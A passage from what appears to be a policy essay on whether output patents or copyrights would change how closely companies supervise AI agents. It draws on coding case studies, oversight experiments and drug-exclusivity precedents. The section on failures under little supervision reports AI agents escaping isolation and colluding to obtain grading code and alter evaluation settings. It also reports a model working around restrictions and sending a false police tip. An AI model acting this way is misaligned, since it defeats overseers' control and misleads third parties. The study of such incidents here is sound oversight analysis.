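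Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner spent most of that time reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. For example, within two minutes of the full run starting, some agents were using commands that disturbed other agents' unfinished work, so he had the instructions changed to forbid those commands.

He estimates that a small team would have needed a year to do the work by hand, with no time for other improvements, and says this wasn't a realistic option. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* adds that a rewrite planned to take nine months can easily take eighteen, or more than two years. So Claude made a project worthwhile that nobody would otherwise have started, rather than replacing a team that Anthropic would have hired.

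The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes that the AI work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He also notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since June and that hardly anyone noticed.

GitHub used AI agents to rebuild the software that runs its coding agent, Copilot. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that this took about three and a half months and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

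The table below illustrates how these savings compare with the value of an output right. Only the AI bills come from the two projects. The table assumes that an engineer costs $250,000 a year, that Bun would have needed four engineers for a year, and that GitHub would have needed six for eighteen months. In the one-firm model, an output right is worth at most the human contribution it makes unnecessary. The table takes that contribution to be three months of rewriting by one engineer at Bun and two at GitHub, so that a person has written enough of the code for ordinary copyright.

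| Illustrative estimate | Bun | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of doing the work by hand | $1,000,000 | $2,250,000 |
| AI bill | $165,000 | $120,000 |
| Staff time with AI | $35,000 | $230,000 |
| Saving | $800,000 | $1,900,000 |
| Most that an output right could add | $62,500 | $125,000 |
| Output right as a share of the saving | 8% | 7% |

The shares would be smaller still if the table included the value of finishing a year early. For Bun, the right would probably be worth almost nothing, because the code is open source and anyone may already use it. The Rust version also follows the human-written original so closely that copying it would probably infringe the original's copyright anyway.

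### How closely people supervise agents

Claude Code users must approve each action before it happens unless they turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Instead of approving actions beforehand, they seem to have let the agent work and stepped in when they saw a problem. The most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, but 17 per cent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

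The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns were growing. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users joined. The rise was steady even when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks users were also learning to trust the agent with more ambitious work.

The US patent office loosened its guidance on AI-assisted inventions midway through this period, but nothing in the trend suggests the change had an effect. This is a weak test, since few programmers think about patents when they decide how long to let an agent run.

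The cost of approving actions is a simpler explanation for removing humans. If a programmer approves 100 actions a day and spends 15 seconds on each, that takes 25 minutes and costs $50 at $120 an hour. Clicking "approve" isn't a creative contribution, so it doesn't help satisfy copyright's human-input requirement. Since copyright law gives the programmer no reason to keep approving actions, an output right wouldn't give them a new reason to stop.

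Anthropic also studied almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them. People had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex, where approving every step takes longer. One small group of actions involved moving sodium metal and containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories. This group had a fairly high average risk score of 4.8 out of 10 but an autonomy score of only 2.9, so people seem to have kept closer control there.

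Claude itself assigned these scores, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether some of the actions were simulated. It also couldn't see checks that customers made later, so people may have supervised more of the work than the figures show. But the data end in early 2026, and agents have spread since then. A later Anthropic study found that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

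### Speed, rivalry and AI research

Cheaper labour explains part of this growth. In another project, OpenAI had three engineers direct its coding agent, Codex, for five months. The project produced about a million lines of code and 1,500 accepted sets of changes, or 3.5 per engineer per day. If a person had to write or rework every change, the engineers would lose most of that speed, regardless of who owned the copyright.

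Companies seem to remove people first where a computer can check the result. Lean checked many of OpenAI's proofs, and the test suite did the same for Bun. Tomašev and colleagues expect faster scientific progress in fields where computers can verify results than in those that need physical experiments. AI can already predict millions of new crystal structures, but confirming that one is real can mean making it in a laboratory. An output right wouldn't make that test easier, although it could make a company more willing to pay for it.

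Rivalry between AI companies gives them a reason to hurry even when they can't own the result. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it drew attention to the model's progress on decades-old mathematical problems, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google had reported advances too. Anyone may reuse a published proof, but the company whose model found it first gains a reputation that can attract customers, staff and investors. Patents on their models' inventions would give these companies another reason to hurry.

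AI companies also use their models to build better AI products. For example, Claude wrote the version of Bun that Claude Code runs on. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from stepping in an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3 times, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They probably stepped in less because the agent needed less help. A company can also keep an improvement to its training methods secret, so it benefits from automating AI research even without an exclusive right in the results.

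The mathematics and software cases show that companies will automate work even if they get no output right, as long as they can use the result immediately and a computer can check it. A new medicine meets neither condition, so these cases are poor evidence about drug companies.

### What the patent figures count

Patent statistics might show whether companies respond to the rights they can already get. *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026) reports figures from the data company IFI CLAIMS, which found that applications on agentic AI were growing faster. *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites WIPO data showing that patent applications of all kinds rose by 4.9 per cent in 2024 to 3.7 million, the fastest growth since 2018. The number of patents on generative AI has risen by more than 800 per cent since 2017.

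These AI patents cover AI systems, including methods for several agents to share a task. A molecule that an agent designed would normally count as a chemical invention, and the statistics would not show that AI was involved. PYMNTS says that agents are producing patentable inventions faster than examiners can handle them, but the figures it cites don't measure those inventions.

So the growth is some evidence that companies want rights in their AI systems. It doesn't show that they built more systems because patents were available, since applications would also rise if companies were inventing more for other reasons. It also doesn't show how they would respond to a right in the output. Patents usually take years to grant, so applications for many of the recent ones were probably filed before agents were common.

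A rise in applications per named inventor would be a better sign. If a drug company used to file two applications a year for each chemist and now files twenty, AI is probably doing more of the inventing. Neither article includes such figures.

### What went wrong with little supervision

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the company was testing their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

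In a related incident that month, five agents used other agents' work to get into OpenAI's own research computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and obtained private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and California later sued the company, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

A person reading the message board might have stopped the attack early, since hundreds of agents took part. Approving every action would have been impractical. If each of the 1,200 agents took one action a minute and each approval took ten seconds, OpenAI would have needed 200 people approving actions without a break. It would have been easier to require a person's approval only when an agent tried to reach an outside computer, and to block all other connections automatically. This works only if the agents can't get around the block.

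On 9 October Anthropic reported less serious failures in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

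In one of these cases, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A person who had to approve each form before Claude sent it would very probably have noticed that this one was going to the police. Someone who only reviewed the records each day could not have prevented the tip but could have told the police much sooner.

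In Anthropic's earlier study, only 0.8 per cent of the sampled actions seemed impossible to undo, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of just under a million.

The people who could have helped in these incidents were safety overseers, not inventors or authors. OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly testing their models, so they had no invention or work to protect and no legal reason to keep a human contributor. The human-input requirement did nothing to prevent the failures. An output right would have made the failures more likely only if it had led the companies to run more agents or check them less, and there's no sign that legal protection affected either decision.

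### The dispute over pace

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort on automated AI development. They wanted tools that would let governments and companies "deliberately pace" that development.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. Amodei gave details in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the largest laboratories, and to let governments block risky training. A laboratory with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

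Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, often by keeping out competitors. The objection has some force, because a large laboratory can afford risk assessments more easily than a small one. But the waiting period would mostly delay the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

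Mitchell and colleagues (2025), who work at Hugging Face, would go further than Amodei. They argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risk to people grows as users give up more control. They wrote this more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident fits their argument, though better isolation might have prevented it without requiring a person to approve each step.

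In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect less sudden change, arguing that organisations take years or decades to adapt to a new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Adoption in software has been faster than that, but no other industry accounted for more than a few per cent of agents' actions in Anthropic's study, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect at an early stage.

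Slowing down could also delay real benefits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. If that's roughly right, even a delay of a few months could cost many lives, and anyone who supports the delay has to believe that it prevents something worse. According to Willison, the mathematician Terence Tao hopes that large groups will work with AI, with people keeping the creative parts and machines doing most of the technical work. OpenAI's October results suggest that mathematicians may not be able to count on keeping the creative parts.

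No side discusses output rights in its main arguments. Amodei's list of measures doesn't include patents or copyright, and the employees' letter is about how fast AI development becomes automated. The omission is understandable because the laboratories have strong reasons to automate their research whatever happens to patent law.

The two kinds of law could still affect each other. Amodei's waiting period would stop a laboratory from using its strongest model to build a successor, but not from using it to invent medicines or materials. If Congress had also created an output right, the laboratory could spend those 60 to 90 days patenting the model's inventions. The laboratory would then lose less by waiting and might accept the wait more easily, but its newest and least familiar model would be doing more autonomous work during the period meant for examining its risks.

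## Experiments on whether a required human adds safety

Requiring a human contribution makes AI systems safer only if the contributor can notice danger and usually does. Suppose the drug company's AI system designs a molecule overnight and then directs a robotic laboratory to make it. A chemist arrives in the morning, studies the structure and improves it. She may well qualify as the inventor, but she couldn't have stopped the system from mixing two incompatible chemicals during the night, because she wasn't there. A technician who watched the laboratory all night could have stopped the pump and prevented a fire, but the company couldn't name him on the patent because he added nothing to the molecule.

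Contributing to content and overseeing safety can overlap when the danger lies in the product itself. A chemist who replaces part of a molecule because it looks toxic may be both inventing and preventing harm. But she can't tell from the molecule's structure whether the system ignored a temperature limit or tried to order a restricted ingredient.

### The European duty to oversee

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is much closer to a safety rule. It requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists the abilities the Act expects overseers to have, including watching for anomalies, interpreting output, overriding it and intervening.

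| | Human-input requirement | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether anyone gets a patent or copyright | To reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| The person's task | Conceive the invention or create the expression | Monitor the system, and override or stop it if necessary |
| When the person acts | Possibly before the system starts or after it finishes | While the system is in use |
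| If nobody does it | The right is refused or invalid | The company breaks the law and may face a fine |

The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the date that applies to them are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Drug design isn't one of the listed uses, and the Act exempts AI systems built solely for scientific research, so the drug company might never have to comply.

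An output right would leave Article 14 unchanged. A European company whose system falls under the Act would still need a human overseer, even if it no longer needed a human inventor. Whether that overseer makes the system safer depends on how well people check AI's work.

### When adding a person improves the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone by 0.23.

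The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. Where people were better, the combination outperformed either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. In one of the experiments, the AI alone identified fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people alone with 55 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and made the final decision were 69 per cent accurate. When the same researchers tested the classification of bird pictures, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

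The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people had to choose between set options, as they do when approving or rejecting an AI system's plan. They gained 0.19 on creative tasks, but that figure is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

Most of these experiments predate AI agents, but newer studies show a similar pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI working alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though that comparison was exploratory. Humans checked only small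 samples of the agents' reading.

A human-input requirement might encourage this kind of division, for example by having the chemist refine molecules that the system proposes. But better molecules don't necessarily make a laboratory safer. The experiments mostly measured average performance, while safety often depends on rare and serious mistakes. A reviewer who wrongly rejects several good plans could still be worth having if she stops the one that would release a dangerous organism.

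### Experiments on supervising agents

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, or to stop looking for problems because the machine hasn't reported any. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which people performed flying tasks. They followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves, and they cross-checked their instruments less when they had automation.

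*Looks Fine to Me*, an October 2026 experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, tested for something similar with a coding agent. The researchers asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic test in two, and passed the test but broke a less obvious requirement in the other two. Participants had reason to look further because the researchers had told them that the test covered only basic functions.

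Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79 per cent of the code they got wrong. Wearable sensors that tracked heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish people who caught a defect from those who missed it, so a company couldn't easily use such devices to tell whether its overseers are paying attention.

A 39 per cent success rate could make checking hard to justify financially. In the earlier laboratory illustration, a $100 check prevented 80 per cent of accidents, saving an average of $200 per experiment. If the checker caught only 39 per cent of dangerous mistakes, the saving would be just under $100, so even a company that had to pay for every accident would be slightly better off without the check. Laboratory hazards may, however, be easier or harder to spot than faults in code.

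Better displays may not make human supervisors more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a web-browsing agent in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. In a first study, 10 of 12 human-supervised attempts to work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

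Requiring a person to approve each action has similar limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment with agents that tried to do more than they should. Participants in the human-in-the-loop group approved 40 per cent of the permission requests they received for such actions. Participants who had written their own permission rules approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions that the rules referred to them. The two groups didn't judge the same mix of actions, so the rules may not have caused the difference.

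These tests were small or artificial, and their participants had little to lose. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, warns that research on oversight relies mostly on artificial checking tasks and has only begun to look at what people do at work. A chemist who could be hurt by a mistake might check more carefully than a volunteer, but she might also have to approve hundreds of actions a day instead of six pieces of code, which could make her less careful.

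None of these experiments compares a person who contributes to content with one who oversees safety. Researchers could test this directly by planting the same hazards in several automated research projects and assigning each project a chemist to improve the molecule, a trained monitor, both or neither. If the chemist stopped few of the hazards, dropping the human-input requirement would reduce safety only slightly.

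### Green's objection to mandatory overseers

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks that requiring a human overseer can do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Many let an agency use an algorithm for decisions such as bail or welfare as long as a person has the final say. Green found that most research contradicts the assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably.

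Green argues that a rule that doesn't work may be worse than no rule because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who signs each decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that official, who may have had no real chance of catching the mistake.

A human-input requirement could create the same false comfort even if no one intends it. Investors or regulators who see a respected chemist named on a patent may assume she supervised the work. Lawmakers may also put off a real safety rule if they think patent law already keeps people involved.

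The usual reply is that overseers fail because companies give them too little training, time and authority. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment offers some support for the points about training and time. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects, compared with 17 per cent for beginners, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on repairing the code, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking for defects.

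Feedback may also help. After three tasks, participants saw how their code had performed, and their success rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. Everyone got this feedback, so practice alone could explain the improvement. Any increase in vigilance may fade quickly. Participants caught half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when a task with correct code came in between. The one-in-eleven figure is based on only six people.

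Authority to stop the system is necessary, but it doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed a problem. The participants could have refused to hand over any piece of code, but still passed on most of the silent defects.

The best reason to think that a human-input requirement could improve safety is that it might preserve human skill. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who leave their work to AI gradually lose the expertise they need to judge its output. A chemist who has to keep designing molecules to earn patents might remain a better judge of an AI system's designs. However, the required contribution would have to be substantial, because a chemist who spends ten minutes changing an almost finished molecule doesn't get much practice.

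Mitchell and colleagues want companies to train overseers to recognise fatigue, rotate them between tasks and build in deliberate pauses before important decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible the action is, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. Fewer approvals would save effort, but overseers are most likely to stop looking closely during a long run of good results.

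Green's solution, which is compatible with much of this, would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before starting. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, similarly treats human review as a safeguard whose timing and effectiveness need testing. A drug company could plant a few harmless errors in its system's plans each week and count how many its chemists catch. Patent law gives the company no reason to run this test, because a chemist who misses every error can still be an inventor.

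### Overstating the human part

When protection depends on a human contribution, a company can get it by exaggerating the contribution instead of making it. In the earlier illustration, a patent added $45 million to the value of the drug company's molecule, so a false account of the chemist's role could be worth up to that much, depending on how likely a court is to discover it.

There is little direct evidence of how often applicants make false claims, since a successful false claim looks like a true one. An experiment with AI art gives some idea of how money affects people's judgement of their own work. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles, 2025) describes an exhibition with 432 participants, some of whom made images with AI while others judged them. The best ten images won money. Creators rated their own images much more favourably than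 other people's when the ratings decided who got paid.

However, creators didn't exaggerate their authorship, and were less likely than evaluators to say that they had authored their images. Lima and colleagues suggest that creators may have realised authorship can bring liability as well as benefits. The prize also depended on quality, not authorship. Patent and copyright law tie the money to inventorship or authorship, so people might exaggerate those instead, but the experiment didn't test this.

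Abbott argues that letting applicants name an AI system as inventor would make them more honest, because they would no longer lose the patent by telling the truth. But companies may have other reasons to hide their use of AI, and experiments on copyright disputes have found one.

Avery and Schuster, in *AI Artists on the Stand*, asked 397 Americans in July 2023 to imagine that a painter was suing a company for copying her work in an advertisement. Half read that the company had hired a human designer, and half that it had used an AI image generator. The pictures were the same in both versions. Participants rated their agreement with several statements from 0 to 6:

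| Statement | Human designer | AI generator |
|---|---|---|
| The two works are substantially similar | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| I would sue if I were the painter | 2.50 | 3.36 |
| I would find infringement if I were on the jury | 2.35 | 3.20 |

The difference on the jury question is about 0.4 standard deviations. Participants also thought the AI version was less beautiful and its use less fair. They awarded average damages of $7,719 against the company that used AI and $5,931 against the one that hired a designer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Avery and Schuster repeated the main questions in October 2023 with 204 new participants and a small business as the defendant. The jury ratings were 2.77 for AI and 1.95 for the designer.

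A company that expects to be sued therefore has a reason to credit a human designer even if the law fully protects AI output. This weakens Abbott's claim, at least for pictures. The participants answered alone online, without hearing lawyers or discussing the case together as real jurors do. Attitudes may also have changed since 2023 as AI pictures have become common. The experiment concerned companies accused of copying, and nobody has shown that jurors treat AI-made inventions the same way.

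False claims could also affect safety. If a company records that a chemist directed every stage of a project, an accident investigator may look for her mistake instead of asking why nobody was watching the system. The company would find it awkward to correct its files, because it could then lose the patent.

### Whether one set of records could serve both purposes

Companies that want patents or copyrights already have reason to record what people contributed. A safety auditor could use some of these records. Dated prompts show what the company asked the system to do, and saved versions of a design show when it changed and who changed it.

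Much of what the auditor needs would be missing because it doesn't help prove that the chemist conceived the molecule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that anyone reviewing an agent's work needs a record of its actions. For the laboratory, that record should include each instruction to the equipment, every warning and near miss, and who was on duty and able to stop the work.

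Even complete records might not show who contributed what. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, argue that when a person and an agent keep responding to each other's work, their contributions often become impossible to separate. They conclude that the law may have to treat human and machine contributions alike. Safety auditors have an easier task in this respect. If an agent orders a hazardous chemical, for example, they need to know whether someone approved the order, which a log can show, but not whose idea the order was.

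The human-input requirement may even discourage good safety records. From a full log of the agent's work, a rival's lawyers could learn that the system had the complete molecule in its files hours before the chemist saw it. The company might prefer to keep the chemist's notes and delete the log after a month. A safety regulator could require the company to keep both, and to generate the log automatically so nobody could choose what it recorded. An output right would remove the patent-related reason for deleting the log, though a company afraid of being sued over an accident might still want to delete it.

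## Exclusive rights given in exchange for safety work

A legislature could offer an output right only to companies that do some safety work in return. The closest precedent is an American scheme that gives drug makers six extra months without competition if they test their medicines on children.

### Six months for testing drugs on children

Doctors often give children medicines that companies have tested only on adults. Companies that could already sell a drug had little reason to pay for trials in children, so in 1997 Congress offered them *paediatric exclusivity*, a six-month delay in competition from generic copies, in return for running those trials.

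The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first sends the company a written request describing the studies it wants. The company may decline. If it accepts and its reports satisfy the request, it gets six more months of exclusivity, added to the patents and other exclusive rights that already protect the drug.

The FDA's *Pediatric Drug Development* (2023), a draft guide for companies, describes the checks. A committee with experts in fields such as paediatrics, toxicology and statistics reviews every request. The agency must publish its reviews of the studies, and the drug's label (the official prescribing information) must describe the results even if the drug didn't work. The company earns the extension whether or not the results are favourable.

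*Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA* reports more than 300 studies and 148 label changes under the scheme by May 2008. By the end of 2012, the FDA had issued 401 requests and companies had completed studies of 189 drugs, according to *Impact of pediatric exclusivity on drug labeling and demonstrations of efficacy*.

Companies probably would not have run the trials without the exclusive rights. *Pediatric Drug Research*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined trial requests from 2002 to 2005. It found that companies agreed to 173 of 214 requests, and that when companies declined, nobody was studying the drugs. About 87 per cent of the drugs granted exclusive rights got new labels, often because the trials showed that children might have been taking ineffective drugs or the wrong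 dose.

### What the six months cost

Between 2007 and 2012, 54 drugs earned the extension through 141 trials. The trials cost the companies $4.9 billion, according to *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?* (Brennan, 2018). The same research, by Sinha and colleagues, found a median net return of $176 million among the 48 drugs with enough data (Healio, 2018). Consumers paid more for the delay in competition than the companies spent on the trials.

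Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues (2024), in *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, studied four drugs. On average, the trials cost $39 million per drug and the pediatric exclusivity extension earned $309 million. The extension earned $42 million for eribulin, which had three trials, and $741 million for ruxolitinib, which had two.

These returns vary so much because the reward depends on sales. Sarpatwari and colleagues assume that generic copies would take 55 per cent of a drug's sales in their first six months. On that assumption, a drug that sells $1 billion in six months gains $550 million from the extension, and one that sells $50 million gains $27.5 million. If the trials cost $39 million for either drug, only the first drug's maker will run them, even if far more children take the second drug. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Kid Tested Government Approved* calls excessive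 rewards the most common objection to the scheme, citing Lipitor, a drug used mainly by adults.

Some groups of children gained little from the scheme. In its first report to Congress, the FDA called it "highly effective" in generating studies but said that some types of drug and some age groups remained poorly studied. The agency's later report, *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act*, covering 2015 to 2020, found that the children's drug laws had still not led to much more research on diseases of newborns.

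*Measuring the Patient Health, Societal and Economic Benefits* estimates the incentive's gross benefits at about $360 billion, so the scheme may have been worth its price. But that figure doesn't subtract what patients and insurers paid, and a smaller reward might have led to many of the same trials.

The reward also gave companies little reason to hurry. The four cancer drugs earned their extensions between 11 and 13 years after the FDA first approved them. A company gets the same six-month extension whenever it finishes the trials, provided the drug still has protection to extend. An AI scheme would need stricter timing, because a check done years after an experiment can't prevent an accident during it.

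A reward based on sales would also encourage companies to supervise their most profitable AI work more closely than their most dangerous. A company might closely supervise the design of a bestselling heart drug and neglect an experiment on a dangerous microbe that is unlikely to lead to a product. Lawmakers could vary the reward instead. *Reconceiving orphan drug market exclusivity as a conditional public-law entitlement* says that the EU's 2026 reform does this for rare-disease drugs, because a fixed term protects some too much and others too little. Most of that reform applies only from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), so nobody knows yet how well it works. An AI version would need someone to rate how dangerous each project was.

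### Proposals for AI output

In *Artificial Intelligence Inventions*, Haochen Sun, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, proposes three principles for patents on AI-generated inventions. The first is to ask who would really control the patent. Courts sometimes look behind a company to the people who run it, and Sun would do the same with an AI system. For the AI system DABUS, that person would be Stephen Thaler. The second is that an inventor must be able to bear the legal responsibilities that come with a patent, such as describing the invention properly. Sun argues that AI systems can't bear them at present. The third is that these patents must leave a healthy public domain, meaning knowledge that anyone may use. Sun concludes that the law shouldn't recognise AI systems as inventors.

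The principle about responsibility comes closest to a safety condition, but it is easy to satisfy. The drug company can take legal responsibility for its laboratory even if nobody was watching the robots overnight. Protecting the public domain might do more for safety, though indirectly, because granting fewer rights would reduce the reward for autonomy.

Wang would rely heavily on AI regulation, which can guide how inventors use AI and impose compliance costs on them. She thinks the United States and Europe have each reached a rough balance. American law sets a high threshold for inventorship but adds no compliance costs for using AI to invent. The European Patent Convention and German law have no mechanism for enforcing true inventorship, but inventors there may face high costs and uncertainty under AI laws.

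Neither side of that balance looks secure for the drug company. The American patent office now treats AI as the inventor's tool, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Also, if careful and careless companies pay the same compliance costs, those costs make autonomous work less profitable without giving anyone a new reason to check it.

*Examining the Challenges of Intellectual Property in AI-Generated Productions* (Mazhar, Zare and Veysi, 2025) suggests either a specific right for AI-generated works or ownership by one of the people involved. A legislature that chose the specific right could require a label saying that AI made the work and give the right a shorter term, which Gabison also suggests as a fallback.

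A shorter term reduces the reward more for some products than for others. If a picture earns a steady income and the interest rate is 5 per cent, a ten-year right is worth 62 per cent as much as a twenty-year one. If a drug reaches the market ten years after the company files for a patent, a ten-year patent is worth almost nothing.

A shorter term also wouldn't make safety checks cheaper. In the earlier example, a two-month check that postponed a drug's launch cost the company $20 million in protected sales. The check would cost the same under any term that started at filing and ended after the launch. A term that started at launch would remove most of this pressure to skip checks.

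A label would show customers that AI made a picture, but not whether anyone had supervised the system. Companies might also leave the label off, since mock jurors in Avery and Schuster's experiments were harsher on a company that had used AI.

### Four possible conditions

Lawmakers could offer the drug company a patent on the molecule that an AI system produced autonomously if the company names a responsible person, discloses the system's role, keeps logs or provides proof of safety oversight. Conditions marked "illustration" in the table are hypothetical, and the costs are assumptions for one laboratory project.

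| Condition | Status | Who could verify it | Assumed cost | Could a company meet it on paper only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named responsible person | Illustration, adapted from Sun's principle on responsibility | The patent office could check the name but not what the person did | Almost nothing, unless the person wants extra pay for the legal risk | Yes, easily |
| Disclosure of the AI system's role | Proposed by Abbott and by de Rassenfosse and colleagues | A court, if a rival challenges the patent | $2,000 for a lawyer's time | Partly, by describing the role vaguely |
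| Retained logs | Illustration | An auditor with access to the company's computers | $500 for storage, and far more for anyone to examine them | Partly, by keeping logs that nobody reads |
| Proof of safety oversight | Illustration | A safety inspector who visits while the work is going on | $550,000 a year | Less easily, if the inspector runs surprise tests |

The company could name an executive who never enters the laboratory. Green's objection that a mandatory overseer can become a scapegoat applies here too. The condition would be more effective if the named person faced personal penalties and had the power to stop the work, because they would then probably insist on real checks before signing.

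Disclosure would give regulators better statistics but wouldn't make any particular project safer. The drug scheme also suggests that lawmakers should say exactly what companies must publish. Pharmaceutical Executive reported that only 45 per cent of the 253 studies companies submitted for the reward between 1998 and 2004 appeared in scientific journals.

At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing 100 gigabytes of logs for 20 years would cost only $480. Nobody could read that much text, so an auditor would have to take samples or search it with software. Rivals might do some of this auditing without public money. If missing logs could invalidate a patent, a maker of generic drugs would have good reason to look for gaps. But it would check only valuable patents, usually years after the experiments, and a missing file would help it challenge a patent as much as evidence of danger would.

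Proof of oversight would cost the most because it requires people. Covering one post in the laboratory day and night takes about five employees, or $500,000 a year if each costs $100,000. Another $50,000 would pay for an outside inspector who tests the staff with planted errors.

A patent office is poorly suited to running such a test because its examiners see an application only after a person or system has produced the invention. A safety agency could set out the tests before the project starts, as the FDA does. A company that passed could attach the agency's certificate to its patent application.

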